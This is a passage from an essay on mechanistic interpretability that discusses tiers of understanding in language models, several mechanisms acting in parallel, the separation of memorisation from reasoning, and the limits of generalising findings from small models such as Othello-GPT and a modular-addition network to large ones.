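A model has principled understanding, the highest tier, when it replaces a store of separate facts with a procedure that generates them, as the modular-addition network did when it grokked. Beckmann and Queloz don't count what an induction head does, even though the procedure is general, because it only copies what came before and doesn't connect facts about a subject.

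They also distinguish crystallised from fluid understanding. The method for modular addition is crystallised, because it took shape during training and then stayed fixed. Fluid understanding would mean discovering a new principle while answering a question, and these experiments don't test for that.

The tiers classify what a model understands, and the four criteria measure how well it understands it. A model could have a robust grasp of a concept but a brittle grasp of a principle, so reaching a higher tier doesn't guarantee better answers, especially if mechanisms other than the one responsible also influence the output.

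### Mechanisms that work in parallel

A model that develops a good mechanism for a task usually keeps its cruder ones. Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. They see little in a language model's architecture or training to limit how many mechanisms it can acquire for the same task.

Sometimes the mechanisms reinforce each other. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and raises the probability of every sport. Another responds to the name and raises the probability of basketball in particular, so neither pathway alone fully explains the answer.

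In other cases, the worse mechanism has more influence on the answer. Researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The models were less willing to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. An argument's validity doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is plausible, so the models relied partly on irrelevant content even though they had a circuit that follows the logic correctly.

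Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for this mixture across whole models. They measured how much small changes to a model's weights increased its average error over many inputs. Weights that serve many purposes should affect the average a lot, while weights that store one memorised passage should barely affect it. Removing the weights with little effect made models much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved their logical reasoning. This suggests that memorised material and general mechanisms are partly separable, though it doesn't show which of them produced a particular answer.

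People use shortcuts too, so relying partly on them doesn't by itself rule out that a model understands. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. If a model lacks this kind of control, finding a good circuit in it gives limited assurance about its answers, and researchers also need to know how often that circuit, rather than a shortcut, determines the answer.

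### From small models to large ones

The small models are most useful as proof of what is possible. Othello-GPT and the modular-addition network are counterexamples to some critics' claim that a system trained only to predict the next token can learn nothing beyond which tokens tend to follow which. They would still be counterexamples even if no large model worked the same way.

The Othello and modular-addition results are much weaker evidence about what large models usually do. Othello is a closed world in which each square has three possible states and nothing is hidden, and Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to the fruit flies that biologists study. The modular-addition network had a single task, and it lost its memorised answers only because of weight decay. A large model has many tasks and ample capacity to store exceptions. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot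 of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to small networks trained on modular addition.

Some of the same mechanisms appear in large models. The remainders that language models track in ordinary addition play much the same role as the small network's circles. Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses a rotation to determine when to start a new line of text: it rotates its representation of the character count relative to the line's length. But when it adds, Haiku combines remainders with rough estimates of size, so finding a familiar part in a large model doesn't show that the rest of the small model's method is there.

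The difficulties are more likely than the successes to carry over to large models. Researchers had every weight of these small networks and a complete mathematical description of the task, and they could test every possible input. They still published incompatible explanations of group composition, and nearly three years after the first account of modular addition they were disputing one of its steps. With large models, researchers have at most the weights, and often only the companies that own the models have those. An explanation of a large model that rests on a few successful interventions therefore deserves less confidence than the clock explanation had in 2023.
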